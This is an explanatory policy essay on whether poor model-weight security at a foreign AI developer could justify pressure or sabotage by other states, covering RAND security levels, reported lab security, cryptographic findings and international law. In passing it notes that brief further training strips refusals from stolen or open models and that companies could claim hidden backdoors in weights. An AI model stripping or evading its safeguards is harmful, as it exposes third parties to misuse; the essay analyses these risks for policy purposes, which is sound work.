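# Weak security at a foreign AI developer as grounds for demands or coercion by other states

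## What are model weights, and how well do leading developers guard them?

A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains some of the most capable AI models. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China. Their models are stored as files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. A government can therefore regard a foreign developer as a danger even when the developer breaks no law and wishes nobody harm, because thieves could take its models and use them against people in other countries. In arms control, such a developer is called a proliferation hazard, meaning a source from which a dangerous capability could spread to actors who did not build it.

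Whether the danger gives that government good reason to make demands, impose penalties or go further is a question of strategy and law, with little precedent so far. Governments complain about the theft of AI technology and restrict trade in it, but there is no public record of one state coercing another because a developer guarded its models badly. The answer depends largely on what a thief would get and how hard the models are to steal today.

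### What a copy gives its holder

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. The model is a very large mathematical function whose general form takes relatively little code to write, and its abilities are stored in the weights. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of predictions, the weights settle and the developer saves them. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described its weights as several terabytes in size, which makes them a large but otherwise ordinary file.

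The cost of copying a model's weights is almost unrelated to the cost of producing them. Training a frontier model occupies a great many specialised chips for months. A copy works exactly as well as the original, and its holder can run it without the developer's permission or knowledge. The thief still needs chips to run the model and some engineering skill, but these are modest obstacles for a state or a rich criminal group. The weights do not include the know-how to train a successor, so a stolen model becomes outdated over time.

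A thief who steals a model's weights leaves most of its safeguards behind. Many safeguards are separate from the model, including filters on the developer's own servers that block dangerous requests and answers, logs, and rules about who may open an account. For example, Anthropic runs Fable 5 behind broader blocking filters and offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations. The two models have identical weights, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so a thief who took the weights of Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5.

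Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training does live in the weights, but it is easy to undo. Researchers using freely downloadable models have repeatedly shown that a little further training removes most refusals, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. This is the basis for the warning in ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) that hostile actors could use stolen models without oversight and bypass their safety mechanisms. The only restraint a thief cannot easily remove is a model's lack of dangerous abilities, because turning off its filters does not give it abilities it never learned.

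A theft of weights is also permanent, whereas a developer can revoke access to a model it hosts. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The company shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of it, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts, and nobody had taken weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the models. A developer cannot withdraw a file from someone else's computer, repair a flaw in it or see how its new owner uses it, and the first holder can pass it to others. Since copying leaves the original in place, the developer may not even notice the theft.

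In the first week of December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, although American officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Banks and ministries around the world rely on the same encryption standards, so weaknesses in them could harm third countries. If a model helped its developer find such weaknesses, someone who stole the model could use it to look for them again.

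### Theft, open release and distillation

Some developers choose to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta and several Chinese developers have done with many of their models. These are called open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can do everything a thief could do with stolen weights, including running the model in private, removing its refusals and keeping it permanently. But an open model becomes available to everyone at the same time, including the people who have to defend against its misuse, and the developer can test it for dangers before release. A stolen model goes to one holder, possibly in secret, and is one that its developer had decided not to release.

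Stealing a closed model also gains the thief less if a openly released model is nearly as good, and the gain shrinks as open models improve. A government that complains of poor security around a closed model has a much weaker case if an equivalent is already available for download, especially if its own companies released it.

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, without taking its weights. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes on AI policy, quotes Anthropic's definition of a "distillation attack" in *Anthropic Risk Report* as the "unauthorized, systematic extraction of a model's output transcripts" to train a separate model, by someone who gets round controls such as regional restrictions. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that American agencies accuse China-based companies of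 doing this to US models. The distiller ends up with a different and usually patchier model. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because the distiller asks questions through the same service as a paying customer. Complaints about distillation therefore concern who gets access to a product, and they show little about weight security, meaning the technical, physical and personnel measures that keep weights from being copied or altered without permission.

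### RAND's five levels

People discussing weight security nearly always use a scale that RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, published in 2024. Its five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, grade a developer by the strongest attacker it can be expected to stop. RAND also gave a rough size for each class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
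| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers taking an easy opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber organisations in their standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

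The steps between levels are very uneven. From SL3 to SL5, the attacker's budget grows a thousandfold and the attacker changes from a criminal gang to a great power intent on stealing these particular weights, so a developer at SL3 is a long way short of SL5. The scale also covers every route to the weights, physical as well as digital, so a developer with excellent network defences still rates poorly if an employee can walk out with a copy.

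RAND's 2024 report provides the scale for rating security, but it doesn't show how a given company rates at the end of 2026. Readers sometimes treat old estimates made with the scale as current. One such estimate, in the forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, was that most AI labs were at SL2 or SL3 and that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development.

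### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. In a story printed by *The Jerusalem Post*, Reuters relayed the report but said it could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the White House on the National Security Council and has examined how the two companies protect themselves, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) quotes her in a longer account of the story.

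According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair criticism of their precision. Outsiders can miss both undisclosed defences and vulnerabilities, so the difference between "at SL3" and "just below SL3" deserves little weight. Some coverage omitted that difference, including the summary above Mehta's (2026) article, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, which describes both companies as "below" the level.

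However, the company and its critics agree on the question a foreign government would care about most, which is whether its security would stop a state attacker. Anthropic protects its stronger models under its own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that this standard aims to stop most attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The report said the standard does not aim to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-like resources, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that handle weights or can request temporary access. The company wrote that defending against these attackers would take investment beyond what it had achieved.

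Six months later, in August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) again left state attackers with novel methods and sophisticated insiders out of scope. The company added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets that bar. Faisal and the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* both describe the passage this way. The strongest model in the February report was Claude Opus 4.6, while the August report covers Mythos 5 and a further system that the company calls only Model 2. Mowshowitz praises the report's openness but thinks the theft of Model 2 would be "extremely bad" and finds the unchanged precautions inadequate. He seems right that security falls behind if it stays the same while the models it protects grow more dangerous.

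The exclusion of insiders also bears on the dispute about levels, because RAND's SL3 covers insider threats as well as criminal syndicates. A developer that keeps out the syndicates but treats its best-placed insiders as out of scope would rate roughly where the two unnamed people put Anthropic. This is only a rough check, since the two scales do not match line by line, but it makes the newspaper's figure more believable than it would be if it rested on two anonymous sources alone.

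*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives three reasons why Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. Developers keep adding computing capacity from different providers, whose security varies, and each addition must be defended. Models improve faster than defences mature, which helps attackers. And as developers check customers more closely and make distillation harder, stealing a frontier model becomes a more attractive way to get one without safeguards.

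The *Financial Times* account covers two companies. It gives no level for Google, Meta or any Chinese developer, and their security can't be inferred from OpenAI's. The newsletter attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier AI companies as a group at roughly SL3. Anthropic's remark that nobody meets the higher bar is consistent with that, but Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' systems, and a company that admits a weakness has an interest in others sharing it. Developers that publish their weights need to guard only the models they hold back. A government that wanted to single out one Chinese developer as worse than its American rivals would need evidence about that developer.

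### What "lax" could mean

If no developer has the security needed against the strongest states, calling one of them lax requires some care, because the word could mean that its security falls below a standard it was supposed to meet, below that of its peers, or below what the danger requires. A developer can pass one of these tests and fail another, which is roughly the situation at the end of 2026.

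RAND's scale is a research organisation's proposal, not an agreed standard, and no treaty obliges a state to hold its developers to any level of it. Companies do set standards for themselves, and outsiders can hold them to those. But Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes determined state attackers from its scope. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, the company could truthfully say it had never promised to prevent that, so ASL-3 is a poor basis for complaint by a state worried about such attackers.

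Common practice is an even more lenient standard. If the frontier companies cluster around SL3, then OpenAI and Anthropic are ordinary, and only a developer clearly below that level would stand out. This standard has some merit. American officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching networks that the CIA and FBI use, as The Jerusalem Post also reported, and a company that cannot keep out such capable attackers has not necessarily been careless. But a whole industry can take too few precautions. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though the trade had no general custom of carrying them. The comparison slightly favors the developers' critics, because SL5 security cannot be bought ready-made as a radio could.

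Measured against the danger, every developer about which there is evidence falls short, though how far short is a matter of opinion. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry, along with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* sets the bar at SL5, arguing that a top state with a strong motive will not limit itself to standard operations. The security needed also depends on the model, so protection that is adequate for one may be far too weak for another held on the same server. Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, because it judged that model less capable of doing serious damage.

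This test is harder still to apply because better protection could slow the development of models, as Mehta reports. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees near sensitive information. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that someone should make them. She may be right even if these steps do slow development. Most people would call a developer lax if it declined practicable protection to avoid losing a few weeks to a competitor. A developer that has done what it can and still could not stop a great power is in a different position, and its only complete remedy is not to have the dangerous model yet.

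So a foreign government needs to decide whether it is complaining that one developer's security is worse than its peers' or that the whole industry's security falls short of the threat. In the first case, it can ask the developer to match what its peers have shown to be possible. In the second, a demand aimed at one company looks arbitrary, and a demand for SL5 by next month is in effect a demand to stop. Rosen also argued, as Mehta notes, that the companies would benefit from the American government's classified threat assessments and specialist help. If she is right, the home state is responsible for part of the shortfall, because it has defences that no private company can buy.

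### How an outside government would know

This all assumes that a foreign government can find out how well a developer guards its weights. The obvious place to start is the developer's own publications, which are the easiest evidence to use in public because the company can hardly deny them, but they are deliberately incomplete. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls on the company's weights, but Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of them without saying which six. The redactions make sense because publishing the gaps would help thieves, but they also leave an outside government unable to judge whether the controls work. Anthropic is also the easiest developer to accuse, because it has written down which attackers it cannot stop. A foreign ministry would have nothing to quote from a rival with worse security and no report. If candour regularly brought pressure from abroad,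 companies would have a reason to write less.

Outside reviews could correct for that, though the ones now available give limited help. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined part of the August report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their review covered the models' behaviour and had little to do with theft, but its terms show the limits of such work. They relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions, and they expect different terms in future. A friendly reader can accept those assurances, but a rival government has no particular reason to. RAND's assessors of the two companies were independent but had no inside access,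 if Anthropic describes their work correctly. Inspectors with both would need an agreement between states, or at least the consent of the developer's own government.

Leaks provide some of the missing information. In 2024 the firm Gladstone AI, which advises American federal agencies, spoke to insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. The Washington Times (2024), reporting on that work, said some leading labs had "pitiful" protection against espionage. The *Financial Times* figure of December 2026 also came from unnamed people. Insiders know things that no public document contains, but they may have grievances or see only part of the company. Their accounts also go out of date quickly. What an employee saw in 2024 is no evidence about a system rebuilt since then. A government can reasonably ask questions because of a leak, but a leak alone is weak grounds for penalizing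 another country.

A government's best information about a foreign developer's security may come from its own spies, and the government will find that information very awkward to cite. The strongest proof that an intelligence service could enter the developer's systems is that one has already done so, but presenting this proof means admitting to the intrusion. The accused state will reply that the complaining government is itself the threat, and may reasonably ask whether it copied the model weights. Disclosure would also show the developer what to fix, which would end the access, and it could expose the people or tools that provided it. If the government withholds the details, other countries have to take its word, and they will remember that it competes with the country it accuses.

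A government in this position can give a private warning or ask an ally with better relations to give one. It can also base its public case on open sources that match what it secretly knows. Such sources now exist for OpenAI and Anthropic in the press reports of December 2026 and in Anthropic's own list of the attackers it does not claim to stop.

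## Would a rival government want a foreign developer to be more secure?

A friendly government that believes a foreign developer guards its models badly will usually want them guarded better. A rival government has reasons for and against. Whoever steals the model might use it to attack the rival, but the rival's own intelligence service may be among the most likely thieves, and security that keeps other thieves out would also hinder that service.

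### How a theft in one country harms another

Suppose a criminal group copies a model's weights from a company in one country. The group trains the model to stop refusing harmful requests, rents chips in a second country, and uses the model to break into hospitals and banks in a third. The third country had no say in how the company protected its servers, could not inspect them, and cannot switch the model off.

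Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people outside the decision that causes it. A developer weighs the money and time that better security requires against what it would lose in a theft, which is mainly its commercial lead and some of its reputation. It barely considers harm to foreign hospitals. The developer's own government has reason to insist on more care, since its citizens are among the possible victims, but it also tends to discount foreign losses. Both can act sensibly given their own interests and still protect the model weights less than the total danger would justify, so a foreign government can complain on this ground without accusing anyone of bad faith.

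How strongly a rival government would want a foreign developer to be more secure depends on who might steal its models. A company or state that steals a model to catch up commercially has no particular wish to see terrorists use it. Groups that want mass harm are rarer and usually less skilled. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise when it released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The paper argues that a similar group with a capable model could do far worse. An engineered pathogen would also spread across borders.

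For a foreign government to face harm, someone has to steal the weights, want to attack, succeed with the model where they would have failed without it, and hit that government's own people. Each condition lowers the odds, so the government's complaint rests mostly on how bad the outcome would be.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave the clearest example so far in a joint statement on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it, and much of it depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) explains that encryption protects online banking, private messages,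 hospital records and critical infrastructure. Because the weaknesses are in the mathematics, they affect banks in São Paulo and New York alike.

The warning from American agencies three days earlier was about these discoveries, which affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) also called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It did not identify the algorithms at risk, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026).

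That same week Anthropic also announced a theoretical attack on two of the newer standards, and the two findings are easy to confuse. Independent cryptographers said publicly that the theoretical attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical, so it threatens nobody for now. The unpublished weaknesses are in other cryptography, and the companies say the post-quantum standards do not share them.

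A central bank outside the United States knows that something it may rely on is flawed, and that two American companies and the American government know what it is and are keeping the methods secret. The secrecy is easy to defend, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the difficulty of warning the public without helping adversaries. But it also makes the bank's safety depend, for now, on security that the bank cannot check, at companies that press reports place at or just below SL3. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that such companies must act in the best interest of "the American people and the world", and a foreign ministry could cite that statement in support of its own demands.

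A thief could also take the notes that describe the weaknesses. They would be short, much quicker to copy than the weights, and useful immediately. Weight security protects only the model, so a government worried about encryption would have to ask about the notes as well.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new cryptography by the first half of 2027, but American and British authorities are aiming for the start of 2031, ABC News reports. If someone stole a practical attack in early 2027, slower institutions might be vulnerable for almost four years. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and upgrading would not protect that data. Some equipment also keeps the same encryption for its whole working life, according to Sabin.

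Still, the example supports a demand for better security less firmly than it first appears. Nobody has said publicly that the weaknesses allow a practical attack. Other researchers can also study the same mathematics, so the secret might not last even if the companies guarded it perfectly. As the joint statement says, "American labs are not the only research labs." Good security gives more time to replace the vulnerable encryption, which would remove the problem. A foreign government might therefore gain more from a confidential warning about which algorithms to replace first than from better security at the companies in California.

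### What a thief gets that nobody can download

How much danger a theft adds depends on how capable the freely available models already are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December 2026 by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a common index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the score of the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

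Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised the result in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, in October.

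These lags roughly show how long a thief's advantage would last. Someone who copied a leading model on its release day would stay ahead of downloadable models for about three months in general capability and six or seven months in hacking. But the measures cover only released models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company keeps a model private for four months and a thief takes it on the first day, the advantage grows to about seven months in general capability and ten or eleven in hacking. The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses were unreleased, so the longer estimate applies to them.

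Free models are already good enough to worry about. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes tests in which GLM-5.3 built working one-click attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw. Still, a gang that can download this capability for free has less need to steal from a frontier developer.

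The lag before open models match a stolen one is a reasonable measure of how long the thief has an advantage, but the harm can last much longer. Operators of power grids and water systems often take years to repair known flaws, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, so a flaw that a thief discovers in the first month may stay useful long after open models have caught up. A pandemic started with the stolen model's help could also continue after a similar model became available for download.

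The accused country could reply that a state that lets its companies publish powerful models has no standing to complain that another country's models might leak. This reply would apply to both China and the United States. Kimi and GLM are Chinese open-weight models, Ergo is an American one, and according to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. If China protested that OpenAI might lose a model, American officials could answer that a Chinese company would probably release an equally capable one within months.

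That answer works well against a complaint about a model's general ability, but badly when the stolen model can do something new and dangerous that no open model can do yet. Defenders use the few months before open models catch up to repair software, replace encryption or prepare treatments, and if the theft is secret, they lose that time without knowing it. The complaint is therefore strongest for the newest dangerous abilities and weakens as open models approach them.

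A government that objects to a foreign model's capabilities would be more consistent if it stopped its own companies from publishing models with the same capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement against publishing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. They think the public release of weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could get them too. A government that agreed would address open releases before leaks.

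### The complaining state as a possible thief

Better security makes a developer's weights harder to steal, which is a loss for a rival that wants them for itself. A simple model shows how this loss compares with the rival's gains. The numbers are illustrative and in arbitrary units, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a government is considering a demand that would certainly succeed. Better security would lower the chance that some third party steals the weights, and the government values this at the fall in that chance multiplied by the harm it would suffer from such a theft. Better security would also lower the government's own chance of stealing the weights, a loss equal to the fall in that chance multiplied by what the weights are worth to it. Pressing the demand has a cost as well, in diplomatic effort and in favours it can't ask for elsewhere. The demand pays when

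fall in third-party theft × harm > fall in own theft × value + cost of pressing.

Suppose that demanding better security would make third-party theft of the weights 5 percentage points less likely, and that such a theft would do the government 100 units of harm. The demand would also lower the government's own chance of stealing the weights by 30 percentage points. The weights are worth 30 units to the government, and making the demand would set it back 2 units. The gain is 0.05 × 100 = 5 and the loss is 0.30 × 30 + 2 = 11, so the government does better to keep quiet and keep trying to steal the weights. The two sides balance when the harm from third-party theft is 220 units, and at 300 units the gain is 15, which makes the demand worthwhile.

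| Case | Gain | Loss | Does the demand pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate harm, capable thief | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.30 × 30 + 2 = 11 | No |
| Severe harm, capable thief | 0.05 × 300 = 15 | 0.30 × 30 + 2 = 11 | Yes |
| Moderate harm, security that stops mainly gangs and insiders | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.05 × 30 + 2 = 3.5 | Yes |
| Moderate harm, government unable to steal the weights | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0 + 2 = 2 | Yes |

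The third case is probably the most useful for diplomacy. A great power may sincerely want a foreign developer to keep out criminals and disgruntled employees, so long as its own spies can still get in. It will be much less keen on SL5, which is meant to stop spies as capable as its own. The developer's home government wants nearly the reverse. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what mattered most for AI security, the top-ranked item was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. If a rival complained about the developer's weak security, the home government could fairly reply that the rival should stop trying to break in.

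The last case suggests that the most believable complaints may come from countries with little prospect of stealing a frontier model, because they share the danger and lose nothing when security improves. But these countries have less leverage, and a great power can ignore a small state's complaint with few consequences.

If a free open-weight equivalent will arrive in a few months, a third party's theft adds less harm and the government's own theft has less value to it, but the loss from pressing the demand stays the same. Halving both the harm and the value in the severe case reduces the gain to 7.5 against a total loss of 6.5, so the demand is still slightly worthwhile. Uncertainty about the developer's response matters more. In the severe case, success would be worth 15 − 9 = 6 before subtracting the loss of 2 from pressing the demand. If the demand has only a one-in-four chance of working,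 its expected worth is 1.5, which is less than that loss.

The model leaves out at least one reason for a rival to reconsider. A government that steals the weights must guard its own copy, which a third party could steal from its laboratories or contractors. A successful theft by a careful intelligence service may therefore increase the danger that the government feared. Developers could also make their weights less attractive to steal. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies announce, truthfully or not, that their weights contain hidden backdoors, so that a thief could never fully trust the stolen model.

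### Sabotage and security in *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* is the best-known argument for threatening another country's AI projects, so it is a natural place to look for an argument that weak security justifies threats. The paper treats sabotage and theft separately, which is easy to miss.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal for sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state racing towards an AI system far more powerful than anyone else's endangers its rivals, because it can dominate them if it controls the system, and the system may threaten everybody if it loses control. Rivals will therefore disable the project before it is finished. Since large data centres are hard to hide or defend, every state can expect this sabotage, which should deter it from trying to build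 such a system. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position.

They set out a ladder of possible actions: espionage, covert sabotage such as spoiling a training run, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. Their example of the ladder lists stolen model weights under covert sabotage, so it treats theft as a weapon for the state making the threat rather than as the danger that justifies the threat.

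The authors discuss security against theft in a separate chapter on keeping dangerous capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They want developers to be able to stop well-resourced terrorist organisations and employees who might leak weights for ideological reasons, but not to try to stop the most capable states. They argue that trying to do so could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. Their remedies include tighter access rules inside companies, government help with vetting and threat intelligence, and international agreements. They recommend persuading China to help keep AI chips out of dangerous hands, and compare this to the American programme that helped secure Soviet weapons material after 1991.

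Neither part supports threats over weak security alone. The trigger for MAIM is a bid for dominance or a serious risk of losing control, and a badly guarded developer may present neither. The chapter on theft does treat weak security as a problem, but it proposes no sabotage to fix it. A broader sentence, which says a state can expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", could be stretched to cover weak security. Superintelligence Strategy also says MAIM works only while the most dangerous capabilities stay with rational actors, so leaks to terrorists would undermine it. These passages give a state a reason to care about leaks, but they don't make sabotage a sensible response.

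Sabotage is poorly suited to making a foreign developer more secure, whether or not it is lawful. It can delay a training run, but it cannot make a company vet its staff. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the weights held elsewhere, including any that thieves already have. A covert break-in also creates or preserves the kind of opening that other thieves need. Threatening sabotage to get better security means pressing a rival to act, perhaps for years, whereas deterrence only requires it to refrain from something. The strategist Thomas Schelling called this kind of threat compellence and thought it generally harder to make work than deterrence, partly because the target has to be seen to give in.

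MAIM even gives rivals a reason to prefer weak security, because a state that means to sabotage only dangerous projects has to see what its competitors are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most companies. If a developer shut out foreign intelligence services, its rivals would know less about what it was building and might assume the worst. Hendrycks and colleagues say that moving researchers to an isolated site would raise the risk of escalation. They suggest replacing some of the spying with inspections, which would let a developer be both secure and open to outside checks if its government agreed.

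Critics of MAIM have mainly questioned whether it would prevent a race for dominance, but several of their points also apply here. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that AI progress is much harder to observe than a missile launch, that the red line is unclear, and that sabotage might only delay a project. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first at something its rival is still building.

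Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information or sharp lines, and they pointed to fully automated AI research as the development that rivals should watch for. That is a reasonable answer for MAIM as they conceive it, because automating AI research would recognisably change what a developer does. Weak security is a much worse trigger because no developer is known to be secure against the strongest states, so the threat would apply to all of them, including the threatening state's own companies.

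### When a security complaint is a pretext

In the incentive model, a government gains from better security only because fewer other thieves succeed. But security can also slow a developer down, and a rival may value the delay for its own sake. Suppose the delay is worth 12 units to the government. In the first case of the table, the demand would then be worth making even if the harm from third-party theft were zero, because 12 is greater than 11. A government worried about terrorists and one worried about market share could send the same diplomatic note, and the recipient couldn't tell from the note which worry was behind it.

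American and Chinese officials have good reason to suspect each other of this. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, agrees that both countries would be in danger if a non-state group used AI to make a biological weapon. But he believes that Beijing uses safety talks mainly to catch up. He says that at the only such dialogue under Biden, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips.

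His own recommendation would do little to reassure Beijing. He wants talks confined to safety, along with a "maximum pressure" campaign of export controls that would widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that a wider lead would eventually give China a reason to negotiate seriously, which may be true. But he also notes that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and a safety request made alongside measures to hold China back would fit that description. An American complaint about a Chinese developer's security would face the same suspicion.

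Chinese officials privately fear that somebody could turn Anthropic's Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon, according to Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*. Theft may not be their main worry about American models. If they fear what the American government would do with Mythos, better weight security would not reassure them, and it might worry them more by keeping the model exclusively in American hands. A Chinese demand that Anthropic guard the model better would then seem odd unless Beijing could say who it feared might steal it.

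The remedy a government asks for is better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gives. A government with a sincere complaint names the dangerous ability, the likely thief and the protection that would stop that thief, and it drops the complaint once the protection is in place. A government that will accept only a halt to development deserves more suspicion, although it may be sincere if no available protection would work. Gekker and colleagues' list of the ten most important priorities includes hardware that protects weights while a model runs and tamper-resistant modules for storing them. A government mainly worried about theft should welcome measures like these, particularly if they take the developer little time. One that loses interest when the developer offers them probably wanted to delay the developer.

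Another good sign is equal treatment. A government that asks a foreign company to meet SL4 should be willing to ask the same of its own companies with comparable models, and to let outsiders check. Otherwise the foreign company can reasonably ask why only its weights are treated as a danger to the world. Sharing intelligence about a particular group of thieves is also persuasive, because it helps the developer without slowing it down, and the complaining government may lose a source by doing it.

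The most convincing proof that a rival government wants a foreign developer to be more secure would be for it to stop trying to steal the developer's model weights. This is also the hardest proof to give, because outsiders cannot easily confirm that an intelligence service has stopped. The closest visible substitute is for the government to press for security strong enough to keep out its own spies.

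A government may be glad to see a foreign developer slowed and still be right that a criminal gang could steal that developer's model. The developer and its home state can accept the parts of a demand that would reduce the risk of theft and refuse those that would only slow them down.

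## Does international law require a state to make its developers guard their weights?

If a developer's home state had a legal obligation to make the developer guard its weights and neglected it, a complaint about that failure is legally sound regardless of who makes it or why. But no treaty in force appears to require weight security explicitly, so a complaining government would have to rely on due diligence, a state's general duty to take reasonable measures against serious harm to other states from activity under its control. That argument would be respectable but uncertain, and much stronger after a theft than before one.

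The international rules that come closest to requiring states to make developers guard their weights were written for other purposes. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, describe the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI as the first legally binding treaty on the technology's risks. Its purpose is to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its drafters deliberately kept its principles general. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property obliges members to protect trade secrets, which could include weights, but only for owners who have taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires states to punish people who break into computers, but it doesn't require anyone to make computers secure. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to secure materials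 for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but no others.

### Four cases on harm to other states

Due diligence developed through case law, and the oldest important case is the Trail Smelter arbitration. Sulphur dioxide from a privately owned metal smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State, and in 1935 Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938 for damage done between 1932 and 1937, and in 1941 it ruled that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that injures a neighbouring state by fumes, when the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence of injury is "clear and convincing". The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct although Canada did not own it.

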